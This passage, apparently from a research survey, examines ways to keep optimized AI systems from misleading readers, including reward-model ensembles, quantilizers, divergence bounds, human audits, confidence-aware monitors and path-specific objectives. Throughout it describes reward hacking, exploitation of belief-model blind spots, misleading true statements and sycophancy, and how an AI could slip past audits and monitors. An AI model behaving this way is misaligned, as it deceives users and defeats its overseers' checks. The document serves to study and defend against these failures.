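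Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The lowest reward and the disagreement penalty reduced the decline in the true score, but Coste and colleagues prevented it only when they also added a small penalty for departing from the base model. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. This suggests that combining margins can reduce performance less than relying on one.

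Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, pairs of reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. On a summarization task, outputs selected by a typical single reward model beat the base model's 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and 90 per cent for ensembles whose members did not.

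The ensembles also shared errors, and training amplified them. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers in the human preference data for a chat assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after training. Summaries roughly doubled in length when training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A system that must satisfy several belief models could become uninformative in the same way.

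Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the lowest reward in the ensemble and found that it worked worse overall than the average or the median. In Coste and colleagues' study, a single reward model stood in for people, so their small models may have shared fewer errors in predicting its scores than reward models share in predicting human preferences. Both studies used another model to evaluate the final outputs, and any errors that model shared with the ensemble would make the ensemble look better than it was.

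Later experiments support the less hopeful view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematical problems from the average verdict of four evaluators. One was the model itself, and the other three came from different companies. Accuracy improved at first, but with extended training it declined while the average verdict kept rising. The experiments tested averaging, not a worst-case rule, and one evaluator changed during training because it was the model being trained.

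*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why agreement within an ensemble is poor evidence. Each judge's score is the true quality plus an error. Adding any quantity to an output's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. For example, three belief models that all predict a misbelief of 0.05 give the same evidence whether they are right or all too low by 0.85.

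In one audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Another audit compared six ways of combining up to five judges, using 32 candidate answers to each mathematical problem. No rule, including the worst-case rule, chose significantly better answers than the plain average. Using all five judges instead of one raised the rate of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and reduced overestimates of quality. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

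Their theory also limits how much search can inflate an ensemble's score. If the errors have thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the overestimate for the best of $K$ candidates is at most about $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ describes the spread of the average error. This limit grows very slowly with $K$. But Afrin and Shihab point out that $v$ is not simply the variance a developer would measure. In the 10,000-message example, using the measured standard deviation of 0.025 in the formula would limit the error to 0.11 after 10,000 drafts, but the real expected error is 0.80.

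A developer can estimate a safer bound from data, given two measures of true quality with unrelated errors. On the mathematical problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a bound no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. A useful bound would take an estimated 100,000 pairs. For a belief model, readers would have to supply that data.

Ensembles also take extra computing time. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to reduce it by giving all the reward models a common network with separate final layers. If shared errors come from pretraining, using a common network probably makes the models more likely to share a blind spot.

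### Capping the density ratio

A developer who can't remove the blind spots can limit how much more often optimization leads the AI to send messages that fall in them. By the density-ratio bound, capping the ratio at $K$ limits the expected model error to $K$ times the measured average. That average is 0.0008 in the 10,000-message example, so $K$ must be below 12.5 to keep the expected error below 0.01, and the AI may send the best of 12 drafts. The exact expected error is 0.0095 with 12 drafts and 0.0103 with 13, which confirms this limit.

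Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed the quantilizer, a system that makes better use of the same limit. It samples from the base distribution restricted to the top fraction $q$ by reward, instead of choosing the option with the highest reward. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, motivates the idea with an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

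Restricting the distribution to a fraction $q$ makes each remaining option $1/q$ times as likely, so for $K = 12.5$, $q$ is 8 per cent. In the example, the quantilizer picks at random from the 800 highest-scoring messages. Even if all ten blind spots are among them, the chance of sending one is 10/800, or 1.25 per cent, and the expected error is 0.01. On average, its message is at the 96th percentile of reward, compared with the 92nd for the best of 12 drafts. No other system with the same limit on the density ratio earns a higher average reward, because the quantilizer makes the highest-scoring messages as likely as the limit allows and never sends the rest.

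A developer can approximate this by having the AI write 100 drafts and send one of the best eight at random. The density ratio is then at most 100/8, or 12.5 again. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer without writing the drafts is harder, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, describes this as an open problem.

In the version of the example where more informative messages earn more, buyers end up best informed at 13 drafts, so a cap of 12 leaves them almost as well informed as they can be. The seller gives up much of the reward that 1,000 drafts would bring, but most of that extra reward comes from misleading people.

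The cap limits performance much more when the best honest answer is rare. If the base model explains a difficult diagnosis correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a system with $K = 12.5$ can do so at most once in 800. The limit applies to good and bad outputs alike because the developer can't tell them apart.

The cap is harder to keep over a conversation. If the AI picks each of ten messages from its top 8 per cent, a whole conversation can become $12.5^{10}$, or about 93 billion, times as likely as it was before optimization. To hold the ratio for the whole conversation to 12.5, the AI would have to pick each message from the top 78 per cent, which is very weak optimization.

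The permitted amount of optimization also depends on the average error, and 0.0008 is a very optimistic figure. With the average error of 0.14 from Shen and colleagues' study, $K$ can be at most 1.4 if the expected error is to stay below 0.2, which rules out even choosing the better of two drafts. This limit is too strict if much of the measured error is random noise that no AI could exploit, but a developer would have to show that.

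### Two bounds based on average divergence

Nobody can find the largest density ratio over all possible outputs of a trained language model. An average over the outputs the model produces is easier to estimate, so researchers often measure optimization by a divergence, which summarizes how far the optimized distribution $q(a)$ is from the base distribution $p(a)$.

The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right)^2,$$

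which is one less than the average density ratio under $q$. Let $\bar e$ be the average error on ordinary outputs and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The increase in expected error is

$$\sum_a q(a)e(a) - \bar e = \sum_a p(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right)\big(e(a) - \bar e\big) \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The equality holds because the term in the first bracket averages to zero under $p$. The inequality follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the root-mean-square values.

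The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $D = \sum_a q(a)\ln\big(q(a)/p(a)\big)$, measured in nats. For any positive number $t$,

$$\sum_a q(a)e(a) \le \frac{1}{t}\left(D + \ln\sum_a p(a)\exp\big(t\,e(a)\big)\right).$$

To see why, multiply both sides by $t$. The right side minus the left is then the KL divergence from $q$ to a distribution proportional to $p(a)\exp(t\,e(a))$, and a KL divergence is never negative. If all errors lie between 0 and $M$, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma says that the logarithm is at most $t\bar e + t^2M^2/8$. Choosing $t = \sqrt{8D}/M$ gives the tightest bound:

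$$\sum_a q(a)e(a) \le \bar e + M\sqrt{D/2}.$$

If errors can't exceed 0.8, this bound tells us nothing beyond about 2 nats, where it reaches 0.8. Ordinary optimization goes well past that. Selecting the best of 12,500 drafts, as Coste and colleagues did, corresponds to about 8.4 nats, and some of their reinforcement-learning runs exceeded 150 nats. A KL penalty may still help in practice, as it did in their experiments, but this bound can't explain why it helps with that much optimization.

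The table shows how much optimization each limit permits in the 10,000-message example if the developer wants to guarantee that the expected error is at most 0.01.

| What the developer limits | Largest permitted value | Average reward rank of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 12 | 92nd percentile |
| Density ratio, with a quantilizer | 12.5 | 96th percentile |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.13 | At most 61st percentile |
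| KL divergence | 0.0003 nats | At most 51st percentile |

The divergence limits are so strict because they must hold even if the optimizer uses all the permitted divergence to make blind spots more likely. A chi-squared divergence of 0.13 is just enough to make the ten blind spots 12.5 times as likely while leaving everything else nearly unchanged. The quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 11.5 and a KL divergence of 2.5 nats, yet its expected error is no higher, because it spreads the increase in probability over 800 messages.

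The KL limit also does not account for how rare the blind spots are. A developer who knew that blind spots made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary messages could allow 0.02 nats, about 75 times as much. With blind spots that rare, the worst possible optimizer at 2 nats would send messages that fall in them 39 per cent of the time, while the general bound allows for 100 per cent.

The chi-squared bound is tighter when errors are similar across outputs. If the average error is 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the density-ratio bound for the same quantilizer is 0.63 and the chi-squared bound is 0.12. A developer can compute both and rely on the lower one.

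### Penalizing rare outputs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to say when optimizing an imperfect reward still improves the true one. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation $r$ above zero on the behaviour of a base policy. Let $\tilde G$ be the gain in the imperfect reward over the base policy and $G$ the gain in the true reward, each in standard deviations. Their theorem states that

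$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The reason is the same as in the derivation above. The imperfect reward splits into a part proportional to the true reward and an unrelated remainder, and optimization can raise the average of the remainder only as far as the divergence allows. The theorem requires the optimized policy to take only actions that the base policy sometimes takes, because otherwise the divergence is infinite.

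To apply the theorem to a system that only minimizes predicted misbelief, we can treat low predicted misbelief as the imperfect reward and low real misbelief as the true reward. Suppose the predictions follow a normal distribution and a quantilizer samples from the best 8 per cent. Its predicted gain is 1.86 standard deviations, but the theorem guarantees a real gain only if the correlation $r$ is above 0.84. Sampling from the best half requires $r$ above 0.60, the lowest threshold for any fraction. The best predictor in Shen and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.46 with how far people's ratings moved. With a correlation that low, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that any such quantilizer improves on ordinary messages, though it might.

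Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence because it penalizes rare outputs more heavily. Suppose that optimization has made 1 per cent of the outputs an AI sends 1,000 times as likely as they were before. Those outputs add about 0.07 to the KL divergence, since the logarithm of 1,000 is only 6.9, but about 10 to the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared penalty is therefore far larger when optimization has led the AI to exploit a blind spot often.

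They tested both penalties in five simulated settings. In one, a few self-driving cars joined ordinary traffic. The imperfect reward was average speed, and the true reward was based on total commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway, which let the traffic already there go faster. In a language-model setting, a larger reward model provided the true score, which was 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is small given the variation between runs.

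The choice of where to measure divergence made a larger difference. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy can stay close to the usual insulin dose at every step and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in individual doses gave slightly worse results than the base policy. Penalizing changes in how often each combination of patient state and dose occurred gave 86 per cent of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, and penalizing changes in the patient's states alone gave about 61 per cent. For a conversational AI, these results support measuring divergence over the whole conversation, including the reader's replies, instead of over each message separately.

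The penalties can also prevent most of the possible improvement. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalized policy achieved about a fifth of the gain possible under the true reward. All these figures use the penalty strength that scored best under the true reward, which a developer would not know.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise that objection and connect the penalty to worst-case rules. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the imperfect one and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact solution. In the notation above, the guaranteed gain is

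$$r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}.$$

A worst-case rule over this set of rewards therefore amounts to a penalty on divergence. This expression is positive for exactly the same policies as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. But it is a better training target because it equals the worst case instead of only bounding it. In the experiments, policies trained on it did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only a little in the language-model setting and had a lower worst case.

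Liu and colleagues acknowledge that too broad a set of rewards makes the policy overcautious. They address this by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This worked well when the features were right, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features the developer had left out. The equivalent for belief models would be a fixed list of the ways readers draw inferences, which helps only if the list is complete.

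They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states that the base policy never reached. Those visits should have incurred an enormous penalty, but the second neural network, which estimated the density ratios, had too little training to recognize those states. For a single message from a language model, a developer can avoid this problem by computing the ratio directly from the probabilities that the trained and base models assign to the message.

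### When harm has no upper limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty gives no protection when the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high measured reward with a KL divergence from the base model close to zero, yet provide no more real value than that model.

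The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a million outputs. Raising that rate to once in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.006 nats from the original policy. Raising the rate of errors above a million to once in a million outputs adds as much reward but requires only about 0.00001 nats. The larger the errors the policy exploits, the less divergence it needs for the same gain.

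The opposite holds when errors are thin-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough can raise it to any level. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably aren't independent of true value.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy-tailed rewards. Rewards for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, while one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The two models therefore did not appear to have heavy-tailed rewards, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward might.

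Errors in belief can't have heavy tails, because a belief expressed as a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. The result about heavy tails matters when a developer measures the harm a false belief causes instead of the size of the error. Two readers may both be wrong by 0.8, one about the colour of a front door and the other about whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, but the second error can do much more harm. Financial losses, or the number of people who act on a false claim as it spreads, may have no practical upper limit.

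A cap on the density ratio still works here in theory. If the average harm of ordinary outputs is finite, the average harm of the optimized system is at most $K$ times as large. In the example where the chance of harm above $x$ is $1/x^2$, ordinary outputs have an average harm of 2, and a quantilizer with $K = 12.5$ keeps the average below 25. The chi-squared bound is useless because the standard deviation is infinite. But the developer has to know the average harm of ordinary outputs, which comes partly from rare disasters. A test of 500 outputs would probably contain no harm greater than about 30, so the developer would not learn from it that harms in the thousands are possible.

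### Comparison with key length

Cryptographers also choose margins against failures that they can't rule out, but they can measure a cipher's margin by the work that the best known attack requires. Without a better method, an attacker has to try the possible keys one by one, and each additional bit in the key doubles their number. The Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days. The cipher's successor has keys of at least 128 bits, so the same search would take at least $2^{72}$ times as long. The best published attack on the full 128-bit version reduces the work only by a factor of about four, which leaves a margin of about 126 bits.

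One could measure a belief model in the same way, by the number of drafts an AI needs to find a blind spot. In the 10,000-message example, that number is about 1,000, or 10 bits. Halving the number of blind spots adds one bit, and so does adding a second model that catches half of what the first one misses.

Each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work but takes the user very little extra computing. With a belief model, each extra bit of safety margin also doubles the developer's work. To show with 95 per cent confidence that blind spots make up less than one message in $2^{20}$, researchers would need about 3 million readings by people without finding a blind spot. Adding another bit, which halves that limit, would take another 3 million readings.

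The count of drafts also measures only random search, and an AI that understands its readers might need only one draft. People trust the figure of 126 bits for widely used ciphers because cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts and publishing what they found. Developers could pay people to get misleading messages past a belief model and publish the easiest method anyone found. Until many capable people had tried, a high figure would mostly reflect a lack of effort.

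## Assumptions and checks that rely less on an exact belief model

Safety margins require some limit on the belief model's errors, and a developer can't measure those errors on outputs that nobody has tested. However, a belief model can differ from a person's actual beliefs and still be good enough for working out what the person values from their feedback.

### Covering a person's beliefs without matching them

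Lang and Forré prove this for belief models that meet a condition they call covering. In their framework, a person values each run of a task by its features, but gives feedback according to the features they believe it has. Write $v$ for the values a person might place on their features. Let $\Lambda v$ be the resulting true value of every possible run, and $\mathcal{E} v$ the feedback the person would give. The developer's model, marked with hats, covers the person's model if for every permitted $v$ there is a $\hat v$ with

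$$\hat\Lambda \hat v = \Lambda v \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{\mathcal{E}} \hat v = \mathcal{E} v.$$

The developer's model can then represent every combination of values and feedback that the person's model allows, even if it uses different features.

Suppose a person judges code by two features, vulnerability (valued at −5) and validity (valued at 2). The developer's model splits vulnerability into overflow errors and leaked passwords.

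| Code block | Person's belief (vulnerability, validity) | Developer's prediction (overflow, password, validity) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid, with an overflow error the person misses | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| B: valid, with a leaked password the person notices | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | −3 |

The developer's model covers the person's. It would still cover it if it wrongly predicted that the person saw an overflow error in block B, because the person doesn't distinguish between the two flaws. It would no longer cover it if it predicted that the person had noticed the flaw in block A.

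Even with a belief model that covers the person's, the developer may still be unable to recover the person's values. From this feedback, the developer can infer that validity is worth 2 and a leaked password is worth −5. But the person never believes they have seen an overflow error, so the feedback is consistent with any value for an overflow error, even +100. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the value of any run. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the person's, any values that fit the feedback give every run its true value.

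A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. Here the person's own model is complete and the developer's is not. The developer can fix this by including a block in which the person does notice an overflow error, or by knowing in advance that the person minds both flaws equally. Lang and Forré use the same kind of advance knowledge in an example where a robot hand presses a button on a small grid. If the developer's model allows mirror-image positions to have different values, a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 in its mirror image cancels out in all the feedback. Requiring mirror images to have equal values removes this ambiguity.

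A linear translation from the developer's features to the person's guarantees covering, even if nobody knows the translation. Each of the person's features must be a weighted sum of the developer's, with the same weights for what happened and for what the person believes happened. In the code example, vulnerability is the sum of overflow errors and leaked passwords.

This is why Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data. Researchers have found that weighted sums of such a network's internal activations often correspond to concepts that people understand. One network would receive what the person saw and is supposed to interpret it only as well as the person did. The developer would fit weights to its activations to predict the person's feedback, then apply the same weights to the activations of a fully capable network that receives a record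 of everything that happened.

Lang and Forré consider the first network the most speculative part. If the evaluator lacks only information, the developer can show the network what the evaluator saw. The method is then essentially ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives the same log as the evaluator during training. If the evaluator also lacks skill, Lang and Forré suggest prompting or training the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

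A prompt may change what a network writes without changing its activations. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which researchers could sometimes tell from a network's activations that a statement was true, even though the network's output contradicted it. In a more encouraging result they cite, the activations of a network trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments helped predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

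Their paper is theoretical and leaves the tests to future work. It has no result for a translation that is only approximately right. It assumes that people value a run in proportion to the strength of its features and can report that value as a number. If people instead compare pairs of outputs, as in ordinary RLHF, the guarantee can fail.

The result is about learning values, which is not enough to guarantee non-deception. To check whether a buyer believes there is a garage, a developer has to know the translation, not just that one exists. Covering also ignores beliefs that affect neither values nor feedback. Lang and Forré describe an extreme case in which a model whose only feature is "goodness" represents a person's values and feedback perfectly, but it predicts nothing about garages. Finally, the result requires the belief model to be right only about the examples on which the developer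 collects feedback, which the developer can choose, whereas a filter needs predictions with bounded errors about whatever the optimized system sends.

### Auditing with real readers

A developer can ask people what they believe before and after they read an output, instead of predicting their beliefs. The outputs have to come from the optimized system, because a sample of ordinary outputs will usually miss the ones that optimization favours.

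Suppose that a fraction $p$ of readings leave the reader misled. The chance that $n$ independent readings include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If none of about 3,000 sampled outputs misleads its reader, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. To reach the same conclusion after finding one failure, the auditor must read about 4,740 outputs, and after finding two, about 6,300. Reading 3,000 outputs at five minutes each takes 250 hours, and any company that trains such a system can afford to pay for that time.

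The limit applies to readers as a whole. If 2 per cent of readers are unusually susceptible, the 3,000 include about 60 of them. Finding no failures among those 60 excludes only failure rates above about 5 per cent, so an AI that misleads one susceptible reader in 25 could pass.

Real readers also make mistakes. If 2 per cent tick the wrong box by accident, an audit of a perfectly honest system will find about 60 apparent failures. Reliably detecting a rate 0.1 percentage points higher than a control group's would take around 250,000 people per group. Showing each of the 60 suspect outputs to five new readers takes only 300 more readings, and an output that misleads most people will then stand out. An output that misleads a tenth of its readers has only a 41 per cent chance of misleading at least one of the five, so this check works best for outputs that deceive nearly everyone.

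### Unexpected questions and later ones

To find false beliefs outside the list used in training, auditors can draw their questions at random from a larger pool that is never used in training. This makes the results for each question less precise. If they have 100 questions and ask each reader ten, about 300 of the 3,000 readers answer any given question, so auditors who find no failures on that question can rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent.

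Asking beforehand can also change the result, because a buyer who has just answered a question about the garage will probably read the message with garages in mind. Auditors can instead question some buyers only before the conversation and others only after it. They then learn the average change in belief, but can't tell which buyers the AI misled.

Questions asked a month later can detect beliefs that form slowly, or that return once people forget a correction. By then, some facts are also easier to check, because the buyer has visited the house or the patient has taken the medicine. But some people don't answer the follow-up. If 1,800 of 3,000 readers answer and none is misled, the audit excludes rates of being misled above 0.17 per cent among people who answer follow-ups. It gives no information about the other 1,200, who may include buyers who stopped opening the company's emails because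 they were disappointed.

Auditors also need to keep their results out of training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that when a model judges its own work, the model and its evaluator may adapt to the same errors. Human audits can have a similar problem even if nobody trains on the results directly. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of an AI, each of which misleads 0.1 per cent of readers, and releases the first version that misleads nobody in an audit of 3,000 readings. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

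Larger samples can correct for this kind of luck. With about 6,000 new readers for each version, the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to 5 per cent. But new readers don't help if the developer keeps fixing the problems found with the same questions, because the remaining false beliefs will increasingly concern things the auditors don't ask about. A developer who finds a serious deception has to fix it, so the next audit should use new questions.

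### When the people who check are wrong

A belief audit tries to measure readers' mistakes, but the auditors must also know the truth, and mistakes by the experts who supply it can hide a deception. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some outputs of an AI system that judges teaching videos, then had experts check the outputs. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They revised 21 per cent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing correct output, so they often seemed to notice a problem without acting on it.

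If experts missed false statements at that rate in a belief audit, 3,000 outputs with no detected failure would exclude only rates above 0.23 per cent. The auditor would need about 6,800 outputs to bring that limit back to 0.1 per cent, and would also have to sort out hundreds of false alarms. This calculation assumes that experts are equally likely to catch each false statement. If they always miss one kind, a larger sample won't reveal it.

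Systematic errors are also the ones an AI can learn to reproduce. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* gives the example of sycophancy, a simple habit that evaluators reward during training.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely studied this bias in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In some experiments, an untrusted model argues for either the right or the wrong answer at random, so a judge who always defers to it scores badly. Deference is harder to detect in ordinary use. If an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 95 per cent of the time but misses every error.

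Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily make a system safer. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. It also cites evidence that mandatory human oversight gives false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking.

More information helps only people who can interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator both camera images and laser measurements. The operator receives the same data as the AI but can't read shapes and distances from a cloud of laser points. Experts can have the same difficulty in their own field. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) found that language models sometimes detected flawed reasoning better than human experts, particularly on a set of medical questions. A developer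 could ask such a model what is true, but the audit would then depend on an AI's honesty.

A penalty based on overseers' scores can tolerate small errors in those scores. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalizes an action according to how far several overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a reference action. If overseer $i$'s scores are never wrong by more than $\sigma_i$, the penalty is wrong by at most $2\sum_i \sigma_i$. The factor of two arises because an overseer can misjudge both actions, just as a belief model can misjudge a reader's beliefs both before and after a message. With three overseers and errors of at most 0.05 each, the penalty is off by at most 0.3. This bound also holds for systematic errors, but overseers who share a misconception are unlikely to know how large their errors are.

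### Monitors that become less certain when people surprise them

An audit takes place before or between releases. Roboticists have developed a way to detect errors in a model of a person while the robot is operating. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a small quadcopter that flies through a room where someone is walking. It predicts that a person in position $x$ will make movement $u$ with probability

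$$P(u \mid x) \propto e^{\beta Q(x, u)},$$

where $Q$ is higher for movements that lead more directly to the person's presumed destination. Other researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the model explains this person at the moment. When $\beta$ is high, the quadcopter expects an almost straight path, and when it is zero, every movement is equally likely. After each movement, the quadcopter uses Bayes's rule to update its probabilities for about ten possible values of $\beta$. If the person turns aside to avoid a coffee spill that the quadcopter doesn't know about, low values become more likely and the predicted positions spread out. The quadcopter then plans a path with a predicted collision risk of at most 1 per cent, which takes it further from the person.

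Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter's flight around them. They compared their adaptive method with two versions that kept $\beta$ fixed, one at a high value and one at a low value. When there was a spill, the adaptive quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When the person walked to an unexpected destination, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues work on the method.

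A chatbot could treat a user's replies similarly. Suppose the belief model predicts that a buyer knows the house has no garage, with a misbelief of 0.05. The monitor assigns a 90 per cent probability to the model being reliable and uses a misbelief of 0.5 if it is not, which gives an overall estimate of 0.095. The buyer then asks whether two cars will fit. A buyer who knows there is no garage would ask this perhaps 2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent if the model is unreliable. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the model is reliable falls to 47 per cent and the estimated misbelief rises to 0.29. If the limit is 0.2, the AI now has to tell the buyer plainly that there is no garage.

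The monitor can't detect that a buyer has been misled about the garage if the buyer never mentions cars. Polite replies can even increase its confidence in the belief model. Suppose the buyer answers "Sounds lovely", a reply that has a 50 per cent chance if the model is reliable and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. After three such replies, the monitor's confidence that the model is reliable rises to about 98 per cent, while the buyer still plans to park in a garage that doesn't exist. Asking the buyer how they would use each part of the house might reveal the mistake. But if training penalizes the AI when the buyer's replies are surprising, it may learn to avoid such questions.

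Robots also have some advantages over chatbots. Fisac and colleagues measured people's positions about 235 times a second, so the quadcopter could correct its path before a collision, whereas a chatbot receives a person's reply only after its message has had its effect. A person walking at one metre per second can be at most a metre from their starting point after a second, however badly the model predicts their direction. But a single sentence can move a belief from one end of the scale to the other, so a monitor that has low confidence in its belief model can rule out very little. The method also assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, while a chatbot's messages are meant to get a reaction.

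### Standards for the truth of statements

One way to avoid modelling readers is to judge only what the AI asserts. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes standards under which an AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that the AI should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false. An examiner can apply this kind of standard to a transcript without knowing what the AI intended or what the reader concluded. It would forbid the seller from inventing a garage, whether or not the buyer had seen a photograph of the street.

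A truth standard would permit the true remark about bathrooms that leads a buyer to expect many bedrooms. In the property experiment by Rogers and colleagues, only slightly more sellers guessed the buyer's plans after the misleading true statement than after the lie, but a truth standard would forbid only the lie. If developers enforce such a standard strictly while rewarding sales, training will favour true statements that have the same effect as the forbidden lies.

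A wider standard could forbid statements from which a reasonable reader would draw a false conclusion. American regulators judge advertising roughly this way, and the parties in advertising disputes often survey consumers to show what an advertisement conveyed. Applying this standard again requires knowing what readers believe, but only for the statements in dispute. A developer can also combine a truth standard with a belief filter. This would stop outright lies that the belief model fails to recognize as persuasive, but not true statements that mislead readers in ways the model misses.

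### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

A developer can try to stop rewarding the AI for causing false beliefs, instead of trying to predict them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines "delicate state" as parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political views. The proposed method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after a default action, so the AI can still affect that state but gets no reward for doing so.

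For example, suppose a seller's reward is the sum of a direct reward for a clear, useful answer and half the probability the buyer assigns to the house having a garage. The house has no garage. By default, the seller does not mention a garage, which leaves that probability at 0.5.

| Message | Direct reward | Belief in a garage | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is no garage | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
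| Claims there is a garage | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Path-specific training favours the honest answer, whereas ordinary training favours the lie. The method also tolerates an inaccurate belief model. If the developer thinks the default belief is 0.3 instead of 0.5, both path-specific rewards fall by 0.1 and the honest answer still scores higher. The developer needs a belief estimate only for the default message, and can get one by asking people who receive it. An error in that estimate doesn't change the ranking because the two parts of the reward are added together. If a clear answer were worth more to buyers who already believed there was a garage, the error could change the ranking.

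*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the method to small games in which one player sends signals to another. During training, the algorithm removes the signaller's influence on the other player's decision. In a war game, this leaves only the reward that the signaller receives directly from its own choice. Honesty earns more of this direct reward, so the signaller learns the honest policy. If honest and deceptive signals earned the same direct reward, training would not favor either.

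An AI that gains nothing from false beliefs can still cause them. For example, the seller could have a third option, a short answer about "easy parking" that earns a direct reward of 0.4 because buyers like short answers, and that raises belief in a garage to 0.8. This answer has a path-specific reward of 0.65, the highest of the three options. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects, and say the method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but not when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. Beliefs about a house seem less stable, since an innocent remark about bathrooms can mislead a buyer. Proving that a state is stable remains an open problem.

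Conversations pose a further difficulty because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. To calculate the reward for a long conversation, a developer would have to simulate how the buyer's beliefs would have changed if the AI had said something else at the start, which again requires a model of the buyer.

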